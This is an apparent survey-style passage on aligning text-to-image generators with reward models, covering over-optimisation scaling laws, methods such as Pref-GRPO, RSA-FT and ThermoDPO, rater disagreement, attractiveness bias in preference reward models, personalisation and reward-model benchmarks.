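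DiffusionNFT (2025) again has the generator make new pictures and a reward model score them, and it rescales each reward to lie between 0 and 1. It then adds noise to the finished pictures, as in ordinary training, so it needs neither the probabilities of individual steps nor a random sampler. For each noisy picture, let v be the velocity that leads back to it, v_old the current generator's prediction and v_θ the new prediction. In its simplest setting, the loss is

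r × ‖v_θ − v‖² + (1 − r) × ‖(2v_old − v_θ) − v‖².

The quantity 2v_old − v_θ is the new prediction reflected across the old one. If v_old is 0 and v is 1, the loss is smallest at v_θ = 2r − 1, where r is the picture's reward. A reward of 1 therefore moves the prediction all the way to v, a reward of 0 moves it equally far in the opposite direction, and a reward of ½ leaves it unchanged. The push away from a bad picture stops at a fixed point, whereas in FlowDPO a larger error on the loser always lowers the loss further.

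### When the score rises and quality falls

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator to raise only its CLIP score, which measures faithfulness to the prompt. After 300 training steps, the CLIP score was 6.6% above its starting value. Over the next 100 steps, it rose only to 7.3% above, while the score from HP, a preference reward model that was not used in training, fell from 1.0% below its starting value to 4.4% below.

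Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a frequent result of reinforcement learning on diffusion models, and attributes it to proxies that capture only part of the true goal.

Drawing the full curve would require fresh human votes at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of text answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found

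- for best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a′ − b′·log d),

where the coefficients depend on the proxy and on the method. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold close to the start.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence at the peak. With invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 at 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 150. The gain is already 0.90 at n = 16, and it has fallen back to 0.66 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, so the fit at the far end was a prediction.

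The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly than the best-of-n curve. It returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning also needs far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a developer can't apply a safe limit in nats for one method to the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continues to reward length when answers have become far too long. The same could happen with a picture's contrast, or the number of flowers around a mug. Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the reversal. Suppose that the proxy equals true quality plus independent random error, and that both follow a bell curve with the same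 variance. On average, half of any increase in the proxy is then real, however large the increase, so the gains are smaller than they look but never turn negative.

Larger proxies declined less. Proxies trained on more comparisons also gave better gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons they were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not improve the score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. They also calculate that collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy at k stages during optimisation would raise the final gold score by b′·d·log k, if the coefficients stayed constant. Unlike a penalty, new comparisons give the proxy training data on the kinds of output that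 the optimised model has started to produce.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a revised form that includes the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ).

In this model, optimising a generator means choosing the best of many candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve. The best of N candidates is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A generator that moves K nats from the original can improve about as much as choosing the best of e^K candidates would, so the gain grows as √K. But M comparisons cover at most 2M different candidates, and the data can't be used to identify good ones outside that set. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original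 gains nothing.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy and best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With realistic label noise, log M fitted marginally better. With larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. In every fit, the returns diminish severely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

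Both groups fitted their formulas on text models, using a reward model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a generator. The coefficients are not a sound basis for deciding when to stop training an image generator. The general shape of the formulas probably carries over, since the reasons for it do not depend on text, but image generators also have weaknesses of their own.

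### Small differences made large

Wang and colleagues trace some of the failures to the advantage formula in Flow-GRPO. Suppose three pictures of a mug score 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302. Their average is 0.301 and their standard deviation about 0.0008, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Pictures scoring 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would get the same advantages. The generator is therefore trained as strongly on a difference that may be a quirk of the reward model as on an obvious one.

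They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with two reward models in turn. With HPSv2, which was trained on people's choices, the score kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures grew unnaturally dark. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores within each group and failed sooner, as the explanation predicts, but two reward models are a small sample.

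Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a judge model compare every pair of pictures in the group. Each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight pictures per prompt, this raised scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge, Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates.

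| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

UniGenBench and GenEval measure faithfulness to the prompt. ImageReward is a preference reward model that was not part of the training.

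Converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards darker images, which is good evidence that the form of the reward matters. Pref-GRPO gained 5.84 points on UniGenBench over training on UnifiedReward scores, but the conversion accounts for only 0.70 of them, and the other 5.14 came with the change of judge.

The explanation also has a gap, because tiny differences count for as much with win rates as they did before. The three mugs have win rates of 0, ½ and 1, which the same advantage formula again turns into −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Win rates do reduce the influence of a single outlier. In a group of eight, one picture far ahead of the rest can get an advantage of 2.65 from raw scores, but only 1.53 from win rates if the judge ranks all eight consistently. Limiting outliers may be the real reason the remedy works.

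The table also shows that a held-out evaluator can miss a decline in quality. Training on HPSv2 scores raised ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, even though scores on the faithfulness benchmarks fell and Wang and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as oversaturated. The comparison between the trained generators relies on such automatic scores and on example pictures. People only helped check UniGenBench's judge model, which agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 questions.

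### Sharp peaks in the reward model

Kim and Sim compare over-optimisation to adversarial attacks, in which an imperceptible change to a picture makes a classifier give a very different answer. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values. If a tiny change to one value shifts the score by a millionth, changing all of them in the right directions could shift it by almost 0.8 without visibly improving the picture. ReFL and DRaFT compute these directions, so a generator trained with either method can learn to make such changes to every picture.

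To measure this weakness, Kim and Sim define the sharpness of a reward model as the average of

r(x) − min r(x + ε), over all small changes ε with ‖ε‖ < ρ.

This is how far the score can fall when the picture changes by less than ρ. A tiny change greatly lowers a high score on a sharp peak but barely lowers one on a broad plateau.

In measurements taken while Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT, greater sharpness went with lower scores from two other reward models, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. However, two quantities that both change during training can correlate even if neither causes the other, and PickScore and ImageReward may have weaknesses similar to HPSv2's.

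An intervention, the training method RSA-FT, provides stronger evidence. Before each update, RSA-FT shifts the image and the generator's weights slightly in the directions that lower the score, then computes the gradient at that point. The generator can then gain only from changes that also raise the score for nearby images and weights.

With AlignProp, which also passes the score back through the generator, ordinary training raised HPSv2.1 on one set of prompts from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT added, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. The effects were much smaller on the larger Stable Diffusion 3, where ordinary ReFL training lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and with RSA-FT it was 22.41.

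RSA-FT also raised the training score, by a large margin with AlignProp. A method that only prevented exploitation of the reward model would be expected to lower that score somewhat, so part of RSA-FT's benefit may come from more effective training. Comparing pictures generated with and without RSA-FT at equal HPSv2 scores would help to separate the two effects. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 raters, which they present as supporting evidence but too small for firm conclusions.

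Sharp peaks in the reward model's score matter most for methods that use its gradient. Best-of-n does not use the gradient, so it can reach a sharp peak only by chance.

### Drift away from realistic pictures

The KL-penalised optimum p* multiplies the original probabilities, so in theory a picture that the original generator could never produce still has probability zero after tuning, however high its reward. Han and colleagues argue that practical training doesn't stay within this limit. The program adjusts a velocity field, which moves the end point of each path, and the new end point may lie outside the set of realistic pictures. They call this manifold drift, because mathematicians think of that set as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels.

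They prove that an update leaves the surface if it moves an end point even partly at right angles to that surface. The proof gives a condition under which drift happens but doesn't show how often real training meets it. They suspect FlowDPO because it rewards a larger error on the losing picture, and the easiest way to increase that error may be to move off the surface.

They tested the idea on a small problem where they could see the surface. Their generator produced points on a curved sheet in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions and a dip as the region to avoid. FlowDPO with β = 1 put 92% of its points above or below the preferred regions, and none of them lay on the sheet. With β = 100, which holds the generator much closer to the original, 88% stayed on the sheet but only 43% were in the preferred regions. Continuing ordinary training on only the winning examples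 put 94% in the preferred regions and 88% on the sheet.

Han and colleagues' own method, ThermoDPO, adds a term to the loss that grows with the generator's error on the winner, so the generator can no longer lower its loss by getting worse at both pictures. In the version they tested, 93% of points were in the preferred regions and 92% were on the sheet.

In an experiment on real pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on pairs chosen for the accuracy of their lettering. It was then evaluated on lettering, GenEval and the preference reward model HPSv3 at two strengths of classifier-free guidance.

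| Training | Guidance | Lettering | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 5.38 |
| None | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 7.18 |
| FlowDPO | 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| Winners only | 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| ThermoDPO | 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO improved the lettering at a guidance of 4.5 but made everything else worse. At 2.0, it greatly improved the lettering and also raised HPSv3, compared with the untrained model at the same setting, so the damage depends partly on how a developer runs the generator after training. Training on winners alone again did very well, beating ThermoDPO on everything except the lettering. In a human comparison on 30 prompts, raters generally preferred ThermoDPO's pictures to the other methods' for visual quality, and ThermoDPO remained competitive on text accuracy.

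The evidence for drift is strong only in the small problem. With real pictures, nobody knows where the surface lies, and Han and colleagues did not measure the distance to it. Drift would lower the scores, but they could also fall if the generator stayed on the surface and favoured plain pictures with large, legible letters. Leaving the original set can also help a weak generator, as Han and colleagues accept. For example, a generator that had never spelled a word correctly would have to produce something new to do so.

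### One target for prompts with different ceilings

Ba and colleagues offer a further explanation, which concerns the prompts. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts, and the range and the maximum of the scores differed widely from prompt to prompt. A sunset over mountains might easily reach a score that no picture of a plain white mug can reach honestly. Most methods nevertheless push all prompts towards one common target, by minimising a loss of the form

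C − Σ_k w_k R_k(x),

where the R_k are the scores, the w_k are their weights and C is a constant. Ba and colleagues argue that once the mug has reached its own ceiling, the only way to raise its score further is to exploit the reward model.

The value of C can't cause the harm in the loss as they write it, because a constant has no effect on the gradient. The more likely cause is that the loss has no stopping point, so training continues on prompts that have nothing left to gain. To add a stopping point, they generate many pictures for each prompt before training and keep those that no other single picture matches or beats on every score. These pictures form the Pareto frontier, and training moves the generator's other pictures for that prompt towards it.

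They also blame weak reward models. On two collections of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred picture 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and the two strongest models, ICT and HP, about 88%. ICT and one of the two collections come from earlier work by members of the same group, so ICT's score may be inflated. When training with weak reward models, they use a vision-language model to check the pictures for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the system drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

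Ba and colleagues report that people preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons. The full system combines targets for each prompt, the removal of weak reward models and the return to earlier versions, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the targets. They also counted how often a picture beat the baseline on all four scores, which a generator exploiting a single score would rarely achieve. With their method, 17% of pictures did so, about 3 percentage points more than with the strongest alternative.

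## What human raters reward

PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, which several of these experiments used for training or evaluation, were all trained on people's judgments of images. Some raters judged images made from their own prompts, while others were paid annotators who followed a written guide. The raters also answered different questions, so the three scores measure somewhat different things.

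### Who judged, and what they were asked

PickScore was trained on the choices of people who had written the prompts themselves. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a website for generating pictures and recruited users through social media. A user typed a prompt, looked at two pictures and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. The site then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. When the paper appeared, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgements on 66,798 prompts. The second public version of the dataset holds 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

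On such a site the shopkeeper would judge her own mug and could reject the vase. But nobody else judges her pictures, so the collection doesn't show whether other people would have chosen differently. The votes also aren't fully independent, because users made about 15 judgements per prompt, and a picture that kept winning stayed on the screen for all of them.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead recruited annotators through a data-labelling company and gave them prompts that other people had written, each with four to nine pictures. Annotators categorised the prompt, rated each picture for its match to the text, its fidelity (roughly, its technical quality) and its harmlessness, and then ranked the pictures. They had a written guide for weighing these qualities when they conflicted. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back for relabelling. After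 two months, the resulting dataset, ImageRewardDB, contained 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

HPSv2 was trained on a larger collection, HPDv2. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs, an average of fewer than two per pair. The successor to HPDv2, HPDv3, was released with the reward model *HPSv3* (2025).

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the instructions given to raters in several preference datasets. Pick-a-Pic told its users to click the picture they "personally prefer". Raters for the HPD collections ranked four pictures by personal aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality. ImageRewardDB's instructions listed match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, but not personal taste. If a prompt asked for a mug and "nothing else", an HPD rater could rank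 a picture that added flowers first for its appeal or last for ignoring the prompt, and either ranking would follow the instructions.

*ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gathers 4.9 million pictures from Civitai, a site where people share pictures and the small add-on models they make them with. Visitors react to a picture with a thumbs-up, a heart, a laugh or a crying face, without being asked a question, and the dataset records the totals. The researchers paid nothing for these reactions, which come from people pursuing their own interests. But the reactions are hard to interpret, since a heart may be for the subject rather than the quality of the picture, and a good picture that few people saw will have few hearts.

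Guo, Xie and colleagues grouped similar prompts and, within each group, paired pictures with high and low HPSv2 scores, using those scores rather than the reactions to decide which pictures were better. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pairs. On prompts about cars, the model scored 0.2741 on HPSv2, compared with 0.2690 after training on pairs from Pick-a-Pic. That gain is unsurprising because they had used HPSv2 to choose the better pictures. PickScore, which they hadn't used to choose pictures, rose only from 0.1993 to 0.2004. The result suggests that Civitai's pictures are useful training material, but it isn't evidence that emoji reveal preferences.

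### Agreement between raters

Xu and colleagues measured how often two people chose the same picture from a pair. Two researchers agreed on 71.2% of pairs, while two hired annotators agreed on 65.3%, even with training and a detailed guide. Random choices would agree on 50%.

An agreement rate of 65.3% is compatible with very different situations. If a share p of raters prefers one of the pictures, two raters picked at random agree with probability

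p² + (1 − p)².

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, two random annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs on average. This could mean that every pair has a clear favourite, with raters splitting about 78 to 22, or that most pairs have none, with raters unanimous on about 31% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A single annotator matched the majority of annotators on only 53.9% of pairs, which is puzzling because a random person should agree with the majority at least as often as with another random person.

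In Pick-a-Pic, friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to guess which picture a user, a stranger to them, had chosen. They scored 68.0%, and PickScore scored 70.5%. Guessing at random scores 56.8% rather than 50%, because an answer earns half a point when either it or the user's choice, but not both, is a tie. Always answering "tie", for example, gets more than 50%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but point out that the people it beat did not know what the user had in mind.

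A researcher can raise agreement by discarding the pairs on which raters disagree. This removes careless clicks and pairs of nearly identical pictures, but it also removes real differences in taste. Suppose nine people judge each pair, and the researcher keeps a pair only if at least eight of them agree. A pair on which 98% of people prefer the same picture survives 99% of the time. If 70% of people prefer the mug with flowers, that pair survives about 20% of the time, and when it does, the flowers have nearly always won with eight or nine votes. The 30% who didn't want flowers have mostly disappeared from the data, and a reward model trained on it would learn that almost everyone likes them.

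Choosing raters by agreement has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues built their test set from prompts labeled by the annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. ImageReward predicted 65.1% of the choices in that set, and might have predicted fewer of the choices made by the annotators who were left out.

Another reason a reward model's accuracy varies so much between test sets may be that the sets treat disagreement among raters differently. HPSv3 predicts 72.8% of choices on Pick-a-Pic's test set, 76.9% on HPDv3's and 85.4% on HPDv2's. The sets also contain different pictures, so these figures don't separate the two causes.

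Raters disagree, but some preferences are common. Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred pictures made with a classifier-free guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3. Kirstain and colleagues also ranked nine generators on 100 photo captions, once by people's choices and once by FID, which measures how closely a batch of pictures statistically resembles real photographs. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.90, so people tended to prefer the generators whose output was statistically less like real photographs.

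### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether raters also reward the attractiveness of the person in a picture, which has little to do with the picture's quality. They recruited 51 people online and kept the data from 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that a computer had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

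The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so that generation errors couldn't affect the result. For each participant, the researchers calculated how much more attractive they found the higher-ranked photograph, averaged over all sets. If attractiveness didn't matter, these averages would scatter around zero. They were mostly positive under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic preference instruction (p = 0.0006). People also tended to give higher ranks to faces they found trustworthy, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

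Only the fidelity result clearly shows a bias, because someone who puts attractive faces first when ranking by aesthetic preference is doing what the researchers asked. Even the fidelity result has another possible explanation, since the more attractive celebrity portraits may also have better lighting and focus. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of the photographs carried the collection's "blurry" label, which is a coarse test. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already placed first.

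The link with attractiveness was stronger under the aesthetic instruction, with a p-value of 0.028 in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect of the wording is plausible, but the study divided 47 people between two instructions, so a larger one is needed to confirm it.

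Mannering and colleagues replayed the participants' choices as matches between two teams to see how such votes might affect a leaderboard. One team had the less attractive photograph from each set of four, and the other had the more attractive generated face. Both teams started with an Elo rating of 1,500, and the researchers averaged the final ratings over 10,000 random orderings of the matches. They then repeated this with the more attractive photographs and the less attractive generated faces.

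| Instruction | Lead of attractive generated faces over less attractive photographs | Lead of attractive photographs over less attractive generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| Both | 124 | 12 |

A lead of 124 points implies winning about 67% of matches, and a lead of 12 points about 52%. The gap in average attractiveness was 34 points in the first selection and only 10 in the second, so the two are not symmetric. A straight line through the two combined results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. Two results are too few to establish such a line, but raters apparently gave the photographs little credit for being real. The generated faces may have been good enough that realism no longer decided which face won, in which case the 124-point lead doesn't mean that raters preferred worse pictures.

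The simulation also selects faces using ratings from the same people whose votes it replays, which makes a large lead more likely. On a real leaderboard, many prompts don't involve faces, and two generators would rarely differ by 34 points in the attractiveness of the people they depict. Mannering and colleagues present the ratings as evidence of a vulnerability, not as an estimate of how distorted existing leaderboards are.

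### From raters to reward models and pictures

A reward model trained on such votes could pick up the same preference. To test this, Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as pale skin, a pointy nose or attractiveness. They made four edits per attribute for each portrait and scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with the caption "a photo of a face". For four of the five preference reward models, attractiveness had the highest correlation of the 40 attributes between edit strength and score (0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS). Two scores that don't come from preference votes, CLIP and an aesthetics predictor, did not have this pattern.

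ImageReward was the exception, with a correlation of 0.30, but the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture. Its annotators' instructions contained the least about personal taste. Mannering and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation, but ImageReward also differs from the others in its raters, its prompts and the network it started from.

The editing model may also make unintended changes, such as smoothing the skin or removing a flaw in the picture. Tests on real photographs avoid this problem. HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels on both CelebA-HQ and a second face collection, SCUT-FBP5500. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in these scores, which is considerable for something the caption doesn't mention. The researchers chose HPSv3 for this test because, by their account, it is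 the only one of the models trained partly on photographs, although *FestDPO* describes HPDv2 as containing real images too.

Raising a reward model's score can make faces more attractive even when the prompt, which the model receives as input, asks for unattractive ones. Mannering and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures with PixArt-α from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", then applied ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward model's score. After 20 steps with HPSv2.1, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and average attractiveness, estimated by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. With SDXL-Turbo, another generator, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The attractiveness network agrees with people's labels only 81% of the time, but that error rate can't explain a jump from 0.15 to 0.87.

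The adjustment also changed the apparent gender and age of the faces. In 300 pictures made with PixArt-α, an automatic classifier labelled 61 faces as male before the adjustment and female afterwards, and only 3 the other way round. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Retraining generators on HPSv2.1 or PickScore also made faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

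As a remedy, Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the score after the reward model has produced it. If S is the original score and A the estimated attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁.

β₀ and β₁ are chosen so that Ŝ stays close to S but carries as little information as possible about A. Across five generators and four reward models, the correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and at most 0.11 after it. The uncorrected correlations are much lower than those for the edited portraits, so attractiveness influences the scores less when pictures also differ in other ways.

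The same network estimated attractiveness (A) for both the correction and the test, and no raters checked whether the corrected scores were still higher for better pictures. That check matters because a misshapen eye makes a face less attractive and also makes the picture worse, so subtracting attractiveness may also remove a deserved penalty for the eye. A developer would also have to switch the correction off for users who ask for an attractive face.

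Changing how votes are collected would address the bias earlier. In the study, asking about fidelity appeared to reduce the bias but not remove it, which gives some support to asking more specific questions. Participants who took longer over the survey also showed less bias, but the difference was not significant, so there is hardly any evidence yet for slowing raters down.

### Predicting one person's choices

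A system trained on pooled votes can't satisfy two people who want different pictures, but one that knew a user's earlier choices might learn that user's taste. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, so researchers can test this. Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, trained a vision-language model on the choices of 2,267 users and tested it on 70. The model received eight examples of what a user had liked and disliked, then predicted which of two further pictures the user liked. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 57.7% for PickScore, which has no information about the user.

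*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar predictor, PrefDisc, as the first stage of a generator that adapts to individual users. The generator receives the prompt and PrefDisc's internal representation of the user's taste. The researchers tested PrefDisc's predictions on real Pick-a-Pic users and simulated ones, and also used it to evaluate the finished pictures. Both papers also tested the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten human experts, and the predictor from ViPer, an earlier system that learned partly from 5,000 simulated users.

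| Predictor | Real users, Mo, Ba and colleagues | Real users, Mo, Zhang and colleagues | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 48.0% | 90.4% |
| ViPer | 55.2% | 52.7% | 81.6% |
| PrefDisc | – | 53.1% | 98.7% |
| Human experts | 57.6% | 57.6% | 98.7% |
| PickScore | 57.7% | – | – |
| Mo, Ba and colleagues' model | 61.7% | – | – |

The papers share several researchers, and their results for Claude and the experts are so close that they may come from the same test. Mo, Ba and colleagues made that comparison on 200 cases, and their own model scored 60.5%. With 200 predictions, the sampling error is about 3.5 points, so the model's lead over the experts could be due to chance. PrefDisc was 3 points better than guessing on real users but almost perfect on simulated ones.

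Much of the gap comes from how Mo, Zhang and colleagues made the simulated users. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a profile of about fifty liked and disliked attributes, such as "woodcut", "muted" or "electric lime". They added some of these attributes to ordinary prompts, generated the pictures, and told Claude to label each picture as liked or disliked by following the profile strictly, without adding its own judgement. The reason for every choice is therefore visible in the pictures and consistent across them. A person who sees several liked woodcuts and several disliked neon pictures can work out the rule, and the experts did so as well as PrefDisc did.

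A real user may reject a picture because it shows a sixth finger, or because it doesn't match an idea they left out of the prompt. Neither reason helps much to predict the same person's next choice, and the examples don't show what the idea was. Mo, Zhang and colleagues also removed pictures that PickScore or CLIP rated poorly, which probably took out many of the easiest choices. Unsuitable training data is a less likely explanation for PrefDisc's low accuracy on real users. When they trained it on real Pick-a-Pic choices instead of simulated ones, that accuracy fell slightly, to 51.9%.

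Real people are also inconsistent. If a user shown the same pair again would choose the same picture only 70% of the time, even a perfect model of that user's taste would be right only 70% of the time, and 61.7% would be a fairly good result. If the user would always choose the same picture, 61.7% would mean the model misses most of what determines the user's choices. Measuring this limit would require showing people the same pairs twice.

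Low accuracy on real users also undermines tests that rely on the predictor. Mo, Zhang and colleagues report that their adaptive generator scored 76.8 with PrefDisc on real users' histories, against 69.4 for the best alternative. But PrefDisc was right about real users' choices only 53.1% of the time. Human comparisons are better evidence, and in these people preferred the generator's pictures to those of six other systems 79% to 97% of the time. However, the participants were judging how well a picture fitted another user's liked and disliked examples, and that user never saw the picture.

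It is easier to predict what kind of picture people will make than which picture they will prefer. In ImageGem, Guo, Xie and colleagues hid each user's latest picture among about a million others and had a recommendation model search for it using the user's earlier pictures. The model placed the right one in its top 100 for 24% of users, compared with about 0.01% by chance. People often return to the same subject and style, which probably makes the search much easier. But fifty portraits of the same dragon may reveal very little about which of two new dragon pictures the user would keep.

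*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most judgements and holds back 50 pairs from each for testing. The resulting 31,550 test choices are enough to detect a very small average benefit from personalisation among heavy users. But for any one user, the sampling error on 50 choices is about 7 percentage points, so a score of 57% would not show that the system had learned that person's taste.

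## Tests of what preference models score highly

Researchers usually test a reward model by holding back some human choices and counting how many it predicts. They can also keep the generator fixed, change one thing in the picture or the prompt, and check whether the score responds as it should. If the prompt changes from "a white mug" to "a red mug", a picture of a white mug should score lower. If the prompt is "a photo of a doctor" and only the race of the doctor in the picture changes, the score should stay the same.

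### Accuracy on held-out choices

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on the output of recent generators, including GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4. Nine judge models compared each pair of pictures in both orders. The researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, because such pairs do little to distinguish reward models. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped those on which the annotators differed widely or had no clear preference. About half were left, including 1,000 for text-to-image generation.

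Gemini 3 Pro, a general vision-language model acting as a judge, agreed with the annotators' majority on 74.4% of these text-to-image comparisons, and GPT-5 agreed on 70.5%. The preference reward models scored lower: 60.2% for HPSv3, 58.6% for PickScore and 54.0% for ImageReward. Guessing would give 50%. The annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time, but that isn't a fair target because the researchers had already removed the pairs that divided the annotators.

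HPSv3 scores 85.4% on HPDv2's test set but 60.2% on the newer benchmark, partly because the easy pairs were removed. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models also struggle because several of them were trained on images from older generators. Results in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) fit that explanation. HPSv3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equal on HPDv3, the collection released with HPSv3, at 76.9% and 76.6%. On the newer benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 75.1%, while HPSv3 fell to 60.2%. Harder pairs alone would probably have hurt both models.

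Even these figures overstate the accuracy of a judge used to help train a generator. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare pictures from a single generator, and these tend to be more alike than pictures from different generators. Gemini 3 Pro judged 79.7% of pairs correctly when the pictures came from two different generators, but only 70.4% when they came from the same one.

Developers of new reward models still report results on this benchmark. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that its reasoning reward model substantially outperformed all the open models that output only a number. *RubricRM* (2026) also used the benchmark, and found mismatched pictures and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, another common test. Two newer benchmarks, both called Omni-RewardBench, cover more kinds of output. *Omni-Reward* (2026) introduces one that spans text, images, video, audio and 3D, and states in words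 which preference the reward model should apply. Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present the other in *Omni-RewardBench*.

A reward model can be highly accurate and still be unsafe to optimise against. Suppose that in 2% of a benchmark's pairs, one picture follows the prompt and the other has unrequested flowers. A reward model that always prefers the picture with flowers but judges every other pair correctly is 98% accurate, yet a generator trained on its score can put flowers in every picture. A less accurate model with random errors might do less harm, because random errors don't consistently reward any one feature.

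Hu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on their benchmark correlates above 0.8 with its usefulness in best-of-8 selection. But choosing the best of eight moves the output distribution by only 1.2 nats, and all seven judges in that experiment were general models. Longer training is a harder test of a reward model. *DiT-Reward* (2026) found that reward hacking emerged at a similar stage of Flow-GRPO training whether the reward came from HPSv3 or from a model built from an image generator. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that optimising one reward tends to raise closely related scores and lower those that measure other aspects of quality.

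### One picture, two prompts

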